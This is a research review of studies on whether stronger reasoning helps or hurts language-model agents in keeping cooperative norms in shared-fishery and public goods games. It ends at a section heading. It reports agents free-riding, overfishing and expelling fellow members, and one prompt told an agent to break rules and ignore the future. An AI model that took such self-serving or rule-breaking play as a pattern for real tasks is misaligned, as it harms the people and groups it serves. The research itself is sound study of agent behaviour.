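# Whether stronger reasoning makes language-model agents better or worse at sustaining cooperative norms

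## The question, and the games used to study it

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads a description of its situation and chooses what to do next. Since about 2024 researchers have been putting groups of these agents into social dilemmas: situations in which each agent gains by not cooperating, but all are worse off if nobody cooperates. Overfishing is the familiar case. Each boat does better by taking more, and if every boat does so the fish run out. The experiments test whether agents cooperate at all, and also whether they can keep up a cooperative norm, meaning a shared expectation that members contribute or hold back. Such a norm lasts because members comply with it and because some of them sanction those who do not. (A sanction is a reward or punishment that one agent gives another for its conduct, usually at a cost to the giver.)

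The results so far conflict. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), fifteen models managed shared resources such as a simulated fishery, and only the largest and most capable ever kept the resource going for the full twelve months. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, did so in 53.3% of runs. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which developers train, usually by reinforcement learning, to reason at length before answering. In both studies, most of the reasoning models contributed less to a common pool than ordinary models did, and many free-rode, benefiting from others' contributions while contributing little or nothing. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) then found that newer models defected in one-off dilemmas with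 or without reasoning, which neither earlier pattern would suggest. Newer systems have since overtaken GPT-4o and the first reasoning models, so the early numbers describe only older models.

### What "stronger reasoning" means, and what the studies measure

Some of this conflict may come from the phrase "stronger reasoning", which covers three different comparisons.

One is general capability, meaning how well a model performs across tasks, as judged by benchmarks, size or generation. The fishery experiments compare models on this basis, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o. Those two models differ in nearly everything, including arithmetic and the ability to sustain a negotiation. A weak model might empty the lake because it cannot work out how its catch will affect next month's stock, and Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the collapses to roughly that kind of failure.

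A different comparison is between a reasoning model and an ordinary one. Li and Shirado, for instance, paired GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1. They assume from the close release dates that the two models in each pair share foundations in training data and algorithms. This is reasonable but hard for outsiders to check. If it is wrong, a difference in behaviour could come from any other change the developer made between the two models.

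The cleanest comparison uses the same model and varies how much it reasons. Some models have a reasoning effort setting for this, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3-mini at low, medium and high. Researchers can also ask an ordinary model to write out its reasoning before it answers, known as a chain of thought, and lengthen that chain step by step.

These comparisons may not agree. A new model could be more capable than its predecessor and cooperate more, but cooperate less when its reasoning effort is turned up.

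"Cooperation" also covers several things that can be measured separately. An experiment can record whether an agent contributes (or, in a fishery game, limits its catch), whether it helps enforce the norm by sanctioning others, and how the group fares over the whole run. One measure can improve while another worsens. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues raised o3-mini's reasoning effort, average contributions rose but average earnings fell, so whether more reasoning helped depends on the measure used. They could afford only one run at the high setting.

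The main studies mix these comparisons and measures in different combinations:

| Study | What varied | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | General capability, across fifteen models | Mainly the group's outcome: how long the resource lasted and how much the agents harvested |
| Li and Shirado | Reasoning against ordinary models; also the amount of reasoning in one model | Contributing, punishing, and group earnings over repeated rounds |
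| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Reasoning against ordinary models; also reasoning effort in o3-mini | Contributing, rewarding and punishing, and earnings |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Models of different makers and generations; also reasoning on or off in Gemini 3 Flash | Cooperation and earnings, under several sets of rules |

### The public goods game

In a public goods game, players choose how much to pay into a pool, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally, whoever paid. Player i's payoff is

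π_i = (e − c_i) + αΣc_j/N

where e is the endowment each player starts with, c_i is what player i pays in, Σc_j is the sum of everyone's payments, N is the number of players, and α is the multiplier. The multiplier has to lie between 1 and N for there to be a dilemma. Each point paid in adds α points to the pool, so with α above 1 the group gains from every contribution. But only α/N of a point comes back to the player who paid, and with α below N that is less than the point it gave up.

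In Li and Shirado's game, four players start with 100 points each, and each either contributes all of them to a shared pool or keeps them all. The pool is then doubled and split equally among the four. If all four contribute, the pool of 400 becomes 800 and each player ends with 200. If nobody contributes, each keeps 100. A lone free-rider keeps its 100 and gets a quarter of the doubled 300, ending with 250, while the three contributors end with 150 each. A lone contributor ends with 50, a quarter of its doubled 100.

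| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

In every row, a player gets 50 more points by keeping its points, so a player that cares only about its own total doesn't need to guess what the others will do. But if all four players keep their points, they get 100 each, when they could have had 200.

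The incentive to free-ride depends on α/N, the fraction of each contributed token that the contributor gets back. It is 0.5 in the game above and in the three-player version that Tewolde and colleagues used, which had a multiplier of 1.5. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used seven agents and a multiplier of 1.6, so the fraction is only about 0.23 when all seven share one pool. A contributor then loses about 77% of each token, compared with 50% in the other two games, and a comparison of raw contribution rates across the studies ignores this difference.

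In a common-pool resource game, players take from a shared stock, such as the fish in a lake, that regrows if they use it lightly and collapses if they overuse it. Cooperating here means taking less, not contributing more as in a public goods game. The stock also carries over from month to month, so, as Piatti and colleagues point out, even a purely selfish agent that wants a large catch over the long run has to consider how much it leaves in the water. A public goods pool starts from nothing each round, so free-riding reduces the next round's pool only if the other players react.

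### The prisoner's dilemma and Nash equilibrium

The prisoner's dilemma has the same conflict with only two players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who discussed puzzles of this shape at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker later supplied the story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. Each player either cooperates or defects, without knowing the other's choice. Tewolde and colleagues used these payoffs (the row player's comes first):

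| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection earns more either way, so it strictly dominates cooperation. Any payoffs will do if they keep this order, from highest to lowest: the temptation to defect alone (T, here 3), the reward for mutual cooperation (R, 2), the punishment for mutual defection (P, 1), and the payoff for cooperating alone (S, 0). Li and Shirado use the same game with payoffs 100 times as large. Each player can keep 100 points or give them to its partner, who receives double, so the four payoffs are 300, 200, 100 and 0.

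A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperating drops from 1 to 0, but mutual cooperation is not, because a player who switches to defecting rises from 2 to 3. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. If both defectors switched to cooperating together, each would get 2 instead of 1. In the public goods game, the only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute nothing.

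The analysis so far assumes that each player cares only about its own points. If an agent instead values its partner's points as much as its own, the payoffs change. When the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 4 to this agent and defecting is worth 3. When the partner defects, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 2. Cooperation is now the dominant choice, so the agent no longer faces a dilemma. A model that cooperates in a one-shot game (a game played once) may therefore be valuing its partner's points rather than miscalculating.

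For the same reason, the meaning of a defection depends on the instructions. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, so a model that defected was partly following instructions. Li and Shirado described the rules but gave no goal, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left goals out of the prompt. A model that free-rides in those two experiments has either adopted a selfish goal on its own or assumed that this kind of game calls for one.

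### Repetition, and what happens when the end is known

In a repeated game, present conduct can affect later rounds, and this changes the sums. Take the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 again, and let δ be the chance that another round follows the current one. The partner cooperates until it meets a defection and then defects for ever, a strategy known as grim trigger. A player who keeps cooperating expects

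2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets 3 once. After that the partner defects in every round, the best reply is to defect as well, and each round brings 1:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ ≥ 0.5.

Defecting gains a player one point now and loses one point in every later round, so it stops being worthwhile once the expected number of later rounds reaches one, at δ = 0.5. (For other payoffs the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P).) Tewolde and colleagues set δ at 0.8, which gives an average of four later rounds. Their agents could see only the last three rounds, which limits how long they can remember a defection, but even three rounds of punishment take about 1.95 points from a defector in expectation, more than the one point it gained.

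In game theory, whether better reasoning leads to more or less cooperation depends on the game. A selfish player who reasons carefully will defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but should cooperate in a repeated one if δ is above the threshold and the partner punishes defection. A player who defects for the extra point in that repeated game has failed to consider the later punishment.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two players who defect in every round are also in equilibrium, because neither can gain by cooperating alone with a partner who never will. People learn to respond to the odds of another round, but only with practice. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from fifteen papers and fitted a statistical model to first-round behaviour. For people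 playing their first repeated game, the model predicts that increasing the chance of another round from about 0.1 to about 0.9 raises cooperation from 49% to 62%. By their fifteenth repeated game, the same change raises it from 20% to 81%. Even with experience, Dal Bó and Fréchette found high cooperation only where cooperating was still a good choice for players unsure of what their partner would do.

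The derivation above also requires that the players not know when the game will end. Suppose both know that it lasts exactly ten rounds. In round ten, both defect because there is no future cooperation to protect. Both can foresee this in round nine, so cooperating then cannot secure cooperation in round ten, and they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

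The argument is valid, but its assumptions are demanding. Each player must be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even a slight chance that the partner will do something other than always defect can make frequent cooperation rational. The argument also requires a player whose partner has cooperated in every round so far to keep expecting a defection in the next. Real people mostly cooperate in long games of fixed length until the last few rounds. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) found that subjects settle into cooperating until some threshold round, and that the first defection comes earlier as they gain experience, so their play does move toward the textbook answer.

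This makes the wording of the prompt part of any experiment on language models. Li and Shirado ran their repeated game for ten rounds without telling the models in advance that there would be more than one. They wanted to avoid a last-round effect and worried that models might draw on published research about how to play repeated games. As a result, a model in its first round had not been told of any later rounds that its choice could affect.

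### Who pays for punishment

In a two-player game, a player can punish a defector by no longer cooperating, and this hurts nobody else. In a group of four, a contributor who withholds its payment hurts the other contributors as much as the free-rider, so retaliation meant to protect cooperation can destroy it. Groups do better when members can punish a specific player, usually at some cost to the punisher. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let an agent spend one token to take three from another. In the punishment games of Li and Shirado, the punisher pays 6 points to remove 30.

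Suppose the four-player public goods game had a second stage with punishment at that last price, and one player has just gained 50 points by free-riding. If one contributor pays 6 points to punish, the free-rider loses 30 and still comes out ahead. If two contributors each pay 6, the free-rider loses 60, which makes free-riding unprofitable. The third contributor pays nothing, but benefits as much as the punishers do if the free-rider reforms. Each contributor would therefore prefer to leave the punishing to the other two, but if all three do this, the free-rider keeps its 50 points.

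Punishing free-riders is itself a contribution that each member can leave to the others, a problem known as the second-order dilemma. The case against punishing is stronger in a one-shot game, because there is no later round in which the offender could behave better. The same reasoning that leads a selfish agent not to contribute can also lead it not to punish. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* (Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu, 2017) explains that punishing the non-punishers only recreates the problem, because someone has to give up some of their own payoff to do it.

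They tested one possible solution with human groups of four, who played a public goods game and could also pay into a common punishment fund. When the fund was scarce, groups reached high contributions only if it was used first to punish members who had not paid into the fund, and only then those who had not paid into the public good. When the experimenters tripled the fund's resources, the order stopped mattering, though groups still needed some punishment of non-payers. But the groups with high contributions in the first experiment earned no more than the others, because the cost of punishment offset the gains, so looking only at contributions would have made the arrangement seem more successful than it was.

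Judging agents by their contributions can also mislead because it overlooks whether they punish free-riders. Tewolde and colleagues count an agent that always cooperates, whatever the others do, as a second-order free-rider, since it never gives up any of its own payoff to punish anyone. A group made up entirely of such agents earns the maximum payoff, but if one free-rider joins, nobody will make free-riding unprofitable.

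## A shared fishery that more capable models preserved longer

Much of the evidence that more capable models cooperate better comes from GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Piatti and colleagues wrote for their fishery experiments.

### How the simulation works

Five agents fish in one lake. All five run on the same language model, but each has its own name and its own memory of events. The lake starts with 100 tons of fish, which is also the most it can hold. Every month has three steps:

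1. Each agent privately chooses a catch between 0 and 100 tons, and the program carries out all five choices at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish at random, ton by ton, until none remain.
2. The program announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat. They can propose limits, complain, make promises or say nothing useful.
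3. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can catch anything again. Otherwise the run lasts twelve months. GovSim has no fines or rewards, so an agent can rebuke an overfisher but can't take anything from it. The only material way to retaliate is to overfish in return, which hurts everyone.

The discussion comes after the harvest, so the agents choose their first catch without an agreement and without knowing what the others will do. If a group empties the lake in the first month, it has no chance to negotiate.

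Piatti and colleagues wrote two other versions with the same mathematics. In the pasture version, shepherds decide how many flocks to send to a shared 100-hectare field, and each flock eats one hectare of grass. In the pollution version, factory owners decide how many pallets of widgets to make, and each pallet pollutes 1% of a shared river. The remaining grass or clean water doubles each month, as the fish do.

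The sustainability threshold is the largest total catch that leaves next month's stock no smaller than this month's. If h is the stock and x is the total catch, sustainability requires 2(h − x) ≥ h, so x can be at most h/2. In a full lake that is 50 tons, or 10 tons per agent.

Piatti and colleagues report several measures for each model:

- Survival time is the number of months the resource lasts, up to twelve.
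- Survival rate is the share of runs that last all twelve months.
- Gain is what an agent harvests over the run.
- Efficiency is the group's total harvest as a percentage of the 600 tons it could have taken sustainably.
- Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so 100% means that every agent harvested the same amount.
- Over-usage is the percentage of individual harvests that exceed the sustainability threshold.

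### The arithmetic of overfishing

If the five agents empty the lake in the first month, they get 20 tons each on average and nothing afterwards. If each takes 10 tons a month for the whole year, each ends with 120 tons.

Small mistakes also matter. Suppose one agent takes 11 tons instead of 10 just once, and every agent takes 10 after that.

| Month | Fish at the start | Shortfall from 100 | Total catch | Fish left before doubling |
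|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 51 | 49 |
| 2 | 98 | 2 | 50 | 48 |
| 3 | 96 | 4 | 50 | 46 |
| 4 | 92 | 8 | 50 | 42 |
| 5 | 84 | 16 | 50 | 34 |
| 6 | 68 | 32 | 50 | 18 |
| 7 | 36 | 64 | 36 | 0 |

The shortfall doubles every month. If the stock is s tons short of 100 and the group takes 50, the remaining 50 − s tons grow to 100 − 2s. In month seven the agents try to take 50 tons but the lake has only 36, so catching one extra ton has lost the group 263 of the 600 tons it could have caught.

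Early on, a small cut in the catch repairs the damage. In month two the group can refill the lake by taking 48 tons instead of 50. By month five it has to cut its catch to 34 tons, and in month seven the stock recovers only to 72 tons even if everyone stops fishing. A group that agrees on 10 tons each therefore also needs to keep checking the stock and lower the limit when the lake isn't full.

A selfish agent's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. If the other four catch 10 tons each, it can take the remaining 60 tons of a full lake, but that leaves nothing for later months. Catching 10 tons a month instead yields 10n tons over the n months remaining, including the current one. Taking the 60 tons therefore yields more only if 60 > 10n, which means fewer than six months remain.

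Even then the agent does better by waiting. Each extra ton taken from a full lake removes two tons from next month's stock. If its four partners show restraint, the agent's most profitable plan is therefore to take 10 tons a month for eleven months and all 60 available tons in the twelfth, for a total of 170.

That plan requires reasoning backwards from a known final month, and the agents apparently didn't know which month was the last. In the fishery prompt, Piatti and colleagues told each agent to optimise its income "in the long run over many months". The pasture prompt is similar, and neither gives an end date.

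If an agent instead expects the other four to ask for everything, it can expect to get 10 tons by asking for 10 and about 20 by asking for 100, and the lake will be empty either way. So emptying the lake in month one is also an equilibrium, as mutual defection is in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents have to settle on the better outcome in the first month, without speaking.

### Which models kept the resource alive

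Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of the three versions. Only five models ever lasted twelve months:

| Model | Fishery (of 5 runs) | Pasture (of 5) | Pollution (of 5) | Survival rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 2 | 53.3% |
| Claude-3 Opus | 3 | 4 | 0 | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 | 0 | 1 | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6.7% |

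All the others scored zero, including GPT-3.5, the two smaller Claude-3 models and every Llama and Mistral model. Most of them destroyed the resource in the first month.

The leading models clearly outperformed the weakest, but it is unclear how they rank among themselves. GPT-4o succeeded in one more run out of fifteen than Claude-3 Opus, but Opus did much better than GPT-4o in the pasture version. Opus also failed in the first month of every run of the pollution version, even though the mathematics is the same. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because agents only have to think about fish, while the other versions involve two linked quantities, such as sheep and grass. Larger size did not guarantee longer survival, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 lasted no longer than the 8-billion-parameter one.

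Survival also doesn't show that a group managed the fishery well, since a group that never fished would have a perfect survival rate. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo both sustained the fishery in every run, but GPT-4-turbo's agents caught an average of 109 tons each, while GPT-4o's caught only 71. GPT-4o's groups gave up about 40% of the available catch.

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, another team (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) reran eight of the models in the fishery, three times each, and found that the same ones passed and failed. They also tested some newer models. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, survived every run and caught 119.4 tons per agent, nearly the maximum. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, emptied the lake in the first month of every run.

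Curvo and colleagues then put both models in the same lake. A group of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent survived all three runs. With three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents, the group survived one run out of three. With two DeepSeek-V3 agents and three GPT-4o-mini agents, it collapsed in the first month of every run. In one conversation quoted in the paper, the GPT-4o-mini agent had caught 20 tons and agreed to reduce its catch to 10 after a DeepSeek-V3 agent objected.

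The number of overfishers matters so much because persuasion can help only if enough fish are left when the conversation starts. If one agent takes 20 tons and four take 10 each, the lake still recovers to 80, and the group can refill it by taking 30 in total the next month. If two agents take 20 and three take 10, the lake recovers only to 60, and the group can take only 10 tons in total the next month if it is to refill.

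Good partners weren't always enough, though. Four GPT-4-turbo agents with one GPT-4o-mini agent failed in all three runs, after an average of 3.7 months.

### A greedy newcomer, and silence

Piatti and colleagues used GPT-4o to test whether a norm that works among agents who behave alike still holds when one behaves differently. Four agents had three months to settle into a pattern before a fifth arrived with instructions to make money, break rules if necessary and not care whether any fish remained in the future.

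Adding a greedy newcomer lowered the survival rate across the three versions from 53.3% to 33.3%, and equality from 94.4% to 71.7%. But every fishery run lasted twelve months. In one run that Piatti and colleagues describe, the newcomer took a large catch in month four, then took less in later months after the others talked to it. The pasture and pollution runs all collapsed, but GPT-4o had survived only three out of ten of these runs even without a newcomer. GPT-4o's norm therefore withstood a greedy member in the fishery, where it was already reliable. The other two versions provide little evidence of how robust the norm is, because there was hardly any stable norm to disturb.

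The test was also somewhat easier than it sounds, because in this experiment the original villagers' prompt had an extra line saying that they cared about their village and its people.

The agents seem to have agreed on limits through conversation. Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo classify the agents' messages, and it labelled 54% as negotiation, 45% as sharing information, and only about 1% as excuses or attempts to punish.

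They also removed the discussion for the four models that had survived more than 10% of their runs. Over-usage rose by 22%, which was statistically significant. Survival time fell by about a month, which was not. GPT-4o still lasted all twelve months in the fishery without discussion, though its over-usage rose from 0.35% to 31.7%. In the pollution version, its survival time dropped from 9.2 months to 2.4.

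Some of the other changes are probably noise. Claude-3 Opus lasted 1.0 months in the pollution version with discussion and 3.8 without it. Nobody speaks until after the first harvest, so discussion can't have caused a collapse in the first month, and the difference must come from chance or a change in the prompts. There is good evidence that talking helps agents restrain themselves, but the evidence that it makes the resource last longer is weaker than Piatti and colleagues suggest by calling communication critical.

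### Did the weaker models fail at the calculation?

Piatti and colleagues tested whether poor foresight explains the collapses by giving each model four sets of 150 short problems, with no other agents present. They measured how well each score predicted survival time across models using R², the share of the variation in survival time that a straight-line fit accounts for.

| Skill tested | R² with survival time |
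|---|---|
| Predicting next month's stock | 0.69 |
| Choosing a sustainable catch alone | 0.92 |
| Calculating the threshold, told that all agents take equal amounts | 0.76 |
| Calculating the threshold, without being told this | 0.82 |

These correlations are strong, but they don't establish that stronger reasoning is what preserves the fishery. In the test with the highest correlation, the agent states how much it would catch, which is nearly the same decision it makes in the game. Stronger models also tend to be better at most things, so almost any test of ability would correlate with survival to some degree.

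When Llama-3-70B was told that everyone would take the same amount, it calculated the threshold correctly in 97% to 100% of problems, depending on the version. But it chose a sustainable amount at most 4% of the time when asked only how much it would catch, and its groups collapsed in the first month of every run. So it could do the arithmetic when asked, but when choosing a catch it either didn't do it or ignored the answer.

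Piatti and colleagues prevented many of these collapses by applying universalization, which in moral philosophy means judging an act by asking what would happen if everybody did it. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink next month. Excluding cases that already lasted twelve months without it, average survival rose by four months and average gain by 29 tons. GPT-4o survived all fifteen runs. Llama-3-70B went from no surviving runs to five out of five in both the fishery and the pollution version, although its pasture runs still collapsed in the first month.

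However, the added sentence both makes the agent think about everybody's behaviour and gives it the sustainable limit, already calculated. When Curvo and colleagues used it with GPT-4o-mini, the agents' average harvest rose from 20 tons to exactly 120, which is what they would get by taking the stated limit every month. The agents may have reasoned morally or just copied the number. Testing the number and the moral question separately would show which. Until someone does that, the result is better evidence that stating the limit helps than that moral reasoning does.

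Changing the story can also help weak models survive without giving them any number. Curvo and colleagues wrote a version in which housemates must remove accumulating trash before the house becomes unlivable. They describe it as mathematically equivalent to the fishery, but eight of the eleven models they tried survived every run, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns, which they never did in the fishery. The researchers suggest that the models had learned human habits of sharing chores, or that they treat avoiding a loss differently from seeking a gain.

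Descriptions of the agents' relationships matter too. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told groups of three agents how they regarded, trusted or influenced one another. In ten of twelve combinations of model and relationship type, groups with entirely positive relations managed the fishery better than groups with entirely negative ones, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. But positive descriptions helped some models and hurt others compared with no description at all.

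Changing the story or making the neighbours friendlier affected GovSim results too much for the benchmark to be measuring only the ability to foresee a collapse. Weak models evidently have some of the necessary ability but use it only in some settings. A more capable model may do better partly because it depends less on such cues, though GPT-4o's uneven results across the three versions show that it depended on them too.

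### Restraint and selfishness

GovSim provides limited evidence about stronger reasoning because the original study included no reasoning models and did not vary the amount of reasoning. Piatti and colleagues instructed every agent to think step by step before naming its catch.

The other limit is that restraint in GovSim benefits even a selfish agent, provided that it plans ahead and expects its neighbours to hold back. The prompt encouraged such planning by setting long-run income as the goal. A lake could therefore survive because agents care about the group or because selfish agents plan ahead. In GovSim, unlike in a one-shot public goods game, a careful selfish agent would catch nearly the same amount as a cooperative one, so better reasoning might help preserve the lake without making agents care more about the group.

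Capable models may not actually behave like far-sighted selfish players. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared models with such players directly. Four agents ran households that generated electricity by day and needed it at night. Each household was about 2.75 kilowatt-hours short per night and could draw on a shared reserve that renewed itself fastest when half full. The agents had instructions to maintain their own supply for as long as the run lasted. They could not communicate and didn't know that the run would last 24 rounds.

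Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied how fast the reserve renewed. When peak renewal was at least the households' combined need of 11 kilowatt-hours, all three models (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3) kept the reserve healthy or very nearly healthy. When peak renewal was 9.17 kilowatt-hours, all three drained the reserve. To sustain it, each household would have had to give up roughly half a kilowatt-hour of the ten it used each night.

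They also calculated what purely selfish players would do under the same rules. These players kept the reserve healthy if they valued each round at 95% of the one before, but at 90% they drained it about as badly as the models did. The calculation assumes an endless game and allows only simple fixed strategies, so the match with 90% is approximate. Still, it shows that selfish players need not ruin the reserve. The models behaved as though they gave too little weight to later rounds, which could reflect poor planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve renews, or doubts about what the others would do.

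### What happened when reasoning models faced a commons

The same study varied reasoning effort while holding the model fixed, in the condition where the fishery renewed least. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured depletion as a reserve gap, the average fraction by which the reserve fell below half full, so zero is best.

| Model | Reserve gap, low effort | Reserve gap, high effort |
|---|---|---|
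| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.455 | 0.102 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.394 | 0.463 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.576 | 0.581 |

More reasoning helped Gemini a great deal, as the optimistic reading of GovSim predicts, but the small increases for GPT and Grok were not statistically significant. Each figure averages ten runs, more than in most GovSim experiments, and each comparison keeps the model and developer the same.

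OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini have played a game that more closely resembles the fishery. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), Borah had four agents share a pool of $120 that doubles each round, up to its original size. Each agent can take up to $30 a round. The agents can't talk to each other, but they can see how many rounds remain, so they know when leaving money in the pool will stop benefiting them.

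The payoffs also differ from GovSim's. In each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves behind. A dollar left in the pool earns each of the four agents 25 cents, or a dollar in total, while a dollar taken earns one agent about 33 cents. The group earns most if nobody takes anything, but each agent earns more in the current round by taking. The game is therefore partway between the fishery and a public goods game.

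Borah then gave one agent more power. A "boss" moves after seeing what the other three took, with the same $30 limit, and a "king" moves last and can take everything that is left. These are the survival rates from five runs each:

| Model | Equal power | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
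| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 40% | 0% | 0% |

With equal power, o3 did as well as any other model, and o4-mini was the only one of the six to fail. With a king, o3 did worse than GPT-4o but better than the other four. Borah classes GPT-5 as a non-reasoning model, and it failed every run with a king, so the results don't divide cleanly between reasoning and non-reasoning models. No two of these models form a matched pair, and with five runs each, a difference of two runs means little.

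The results weaken the idea that foresight separates success from failure. Borah also tested the models on the skills the game needs. GPT-4o-mini always identified a sustainable amount to take, but its pool still collapsed within one or two rounds when one agent was king. Across the six models, survival followed how much the powerful agent took and had little to do with how accurately the models reasoned about the pool. GPT-4o-mini's perfect record under equal power is surprising, because it emptied the GovSim lake in the first month every time. Its behavior evidently depends on the details of the game.

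### When the agents write their own rules

In Ostrom's account of real commons, which Borah cites as a starting point, communities often succeed because they govern themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents in a GovSim fishery propose laws and vote on them after each harvest. The laws were short Python programs that could limit catches, impose penalties, move savings between members or expel someone. The simulation tested each law on a copy of the current state and showed voters its immediate effects. If a majority approved the law, it then ran automatically every round.

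Rehm also required each agent to consume 7 tons a month. An agent that can't cover this from its catch and savings drops out for good. In the standard lake this is easy, since five agents need 35 tons and the lake can yield 50.

In 52.5% of runs without laws, eight newer models sustained the lake's fishery for twelve months and nobody starved. With laws, the figure rose to 75.0%. The difference is statistically significant before correction (p = 0.035) but not after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.211), so it is only suggestive. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved the most, from no successes in five runs to four in five.

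The runs without laws also offer a rough check on whether larger models still do better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in three of five runs and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in none. GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in all five and the smaller Nano in four. But Mistral Small 4 succeeded in three and Mistral Large 3 in none. Mistral Large never overfished, and its lake lasted all twelve months in every run, which would give it a perfect survival rate on GovSim's original measure. On average, though, only 1.6 of its five agents were still in the game at the end.

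Rehm tested extended reasoning only in a much harsher lake, whose capacity shrinks to 56 tons. Its sustainable yield is 28 tons, enough to feed four agents but not five. With laws available, agents without extended reasoning avoided starvation for twelve months in 2.5% of runs. With extended reasoning, they did so in 27.5%, or 11 of 40 runs. The effect again varied by model. GPT-5.4 Nano and Mini each went from avoiding starvation in no runs to avoiding it in three out of five, while Qwen 3.5 Flash's lake went from lasting to the end in three runs to lasting in none.

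All eleven successes involved expelling members. Rehm's measure still counts these communities as intact because nobody starved. The reasoning agents proposed more expulsions and were more willing to vote for them. Fifteen of the forty runs with extended reasoning still had members in month twelve. Rehm's averages imply that these groups ended with about 2.2 members, although the lake could have fed four.

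Ordinary agents given a starting treasury of 100 tons had the same success rate, 27.5%, but the outcome for members differed, with all five staying to the end in ten of the eleven successes. The agents still had to pass laws to share out the treasury.

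## One-shot games in which reasoning lowered cooperation

Unlike the fishery, a one-shot public goods game gives a selfish agent no reason to cooperate, so it can show whether reasoning changes an agent's willingness to sacrifice for the group. Li and Shirado tested this in three experiments, in which they made one model reason for longer, compared five reasoning models with ordinary ones, and then put both kinds in the same groups for ten rounds.

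### Making GPT-4o reason before it chose

In their first experiment, Li and Shirado had GPT-4o play a four-player public goods game in which each player either contributes all of its 100 points or keeps them. They ran 100 trials in each condition. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. When it had to write out five or six reasoning steps first, the contribution rate fell by roughly 60%, and with fifteen steps it was 33%. Most of the drop came with the first few steps, and longer chains did not restore cooperation.

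In one five-step trial, GPT-4o clarified the objective, worked out the consequences of contributing and of keeping its points, compared them, and then allowed for uncertainty while maximising its self-interest. Li and Shirado had given it the rules but no goal, so GPT-4o adopted the aim of maximising its own total at some point in its reasoning. Comparing the outcomes doesn't settle the choice. A player who keeps its points ends up 50 points better off and leaves the group as a whole 100 points worse off, and a model could write down both facts and still contribute.

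In another condition, GPT-4o answered and was then told, "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." Cooperation fell by 57.7%, to about 41%. This must be a relative fall, because the difference between two counts out of 100 would be a whole number of percentage points.

The reflection result is weaker evidence than the chain-of-thought result. Asking a model to answer again can suggest that its first answer was wrong, and because GPT-4o's first answer was nearly always to contribute, almost any change of answer would lower cooperation. Li and Shirado did not test a condition that asked for a second answer without mentioning reflection or outcomes. A model that picked at random the second time would contribute in about half of trials, and 100 trials are too few to clearly distinguish that rate from 41%. Random picking is a much less likely explanation for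 the 33% after fifteen steps.

### Five pairs of models in six games

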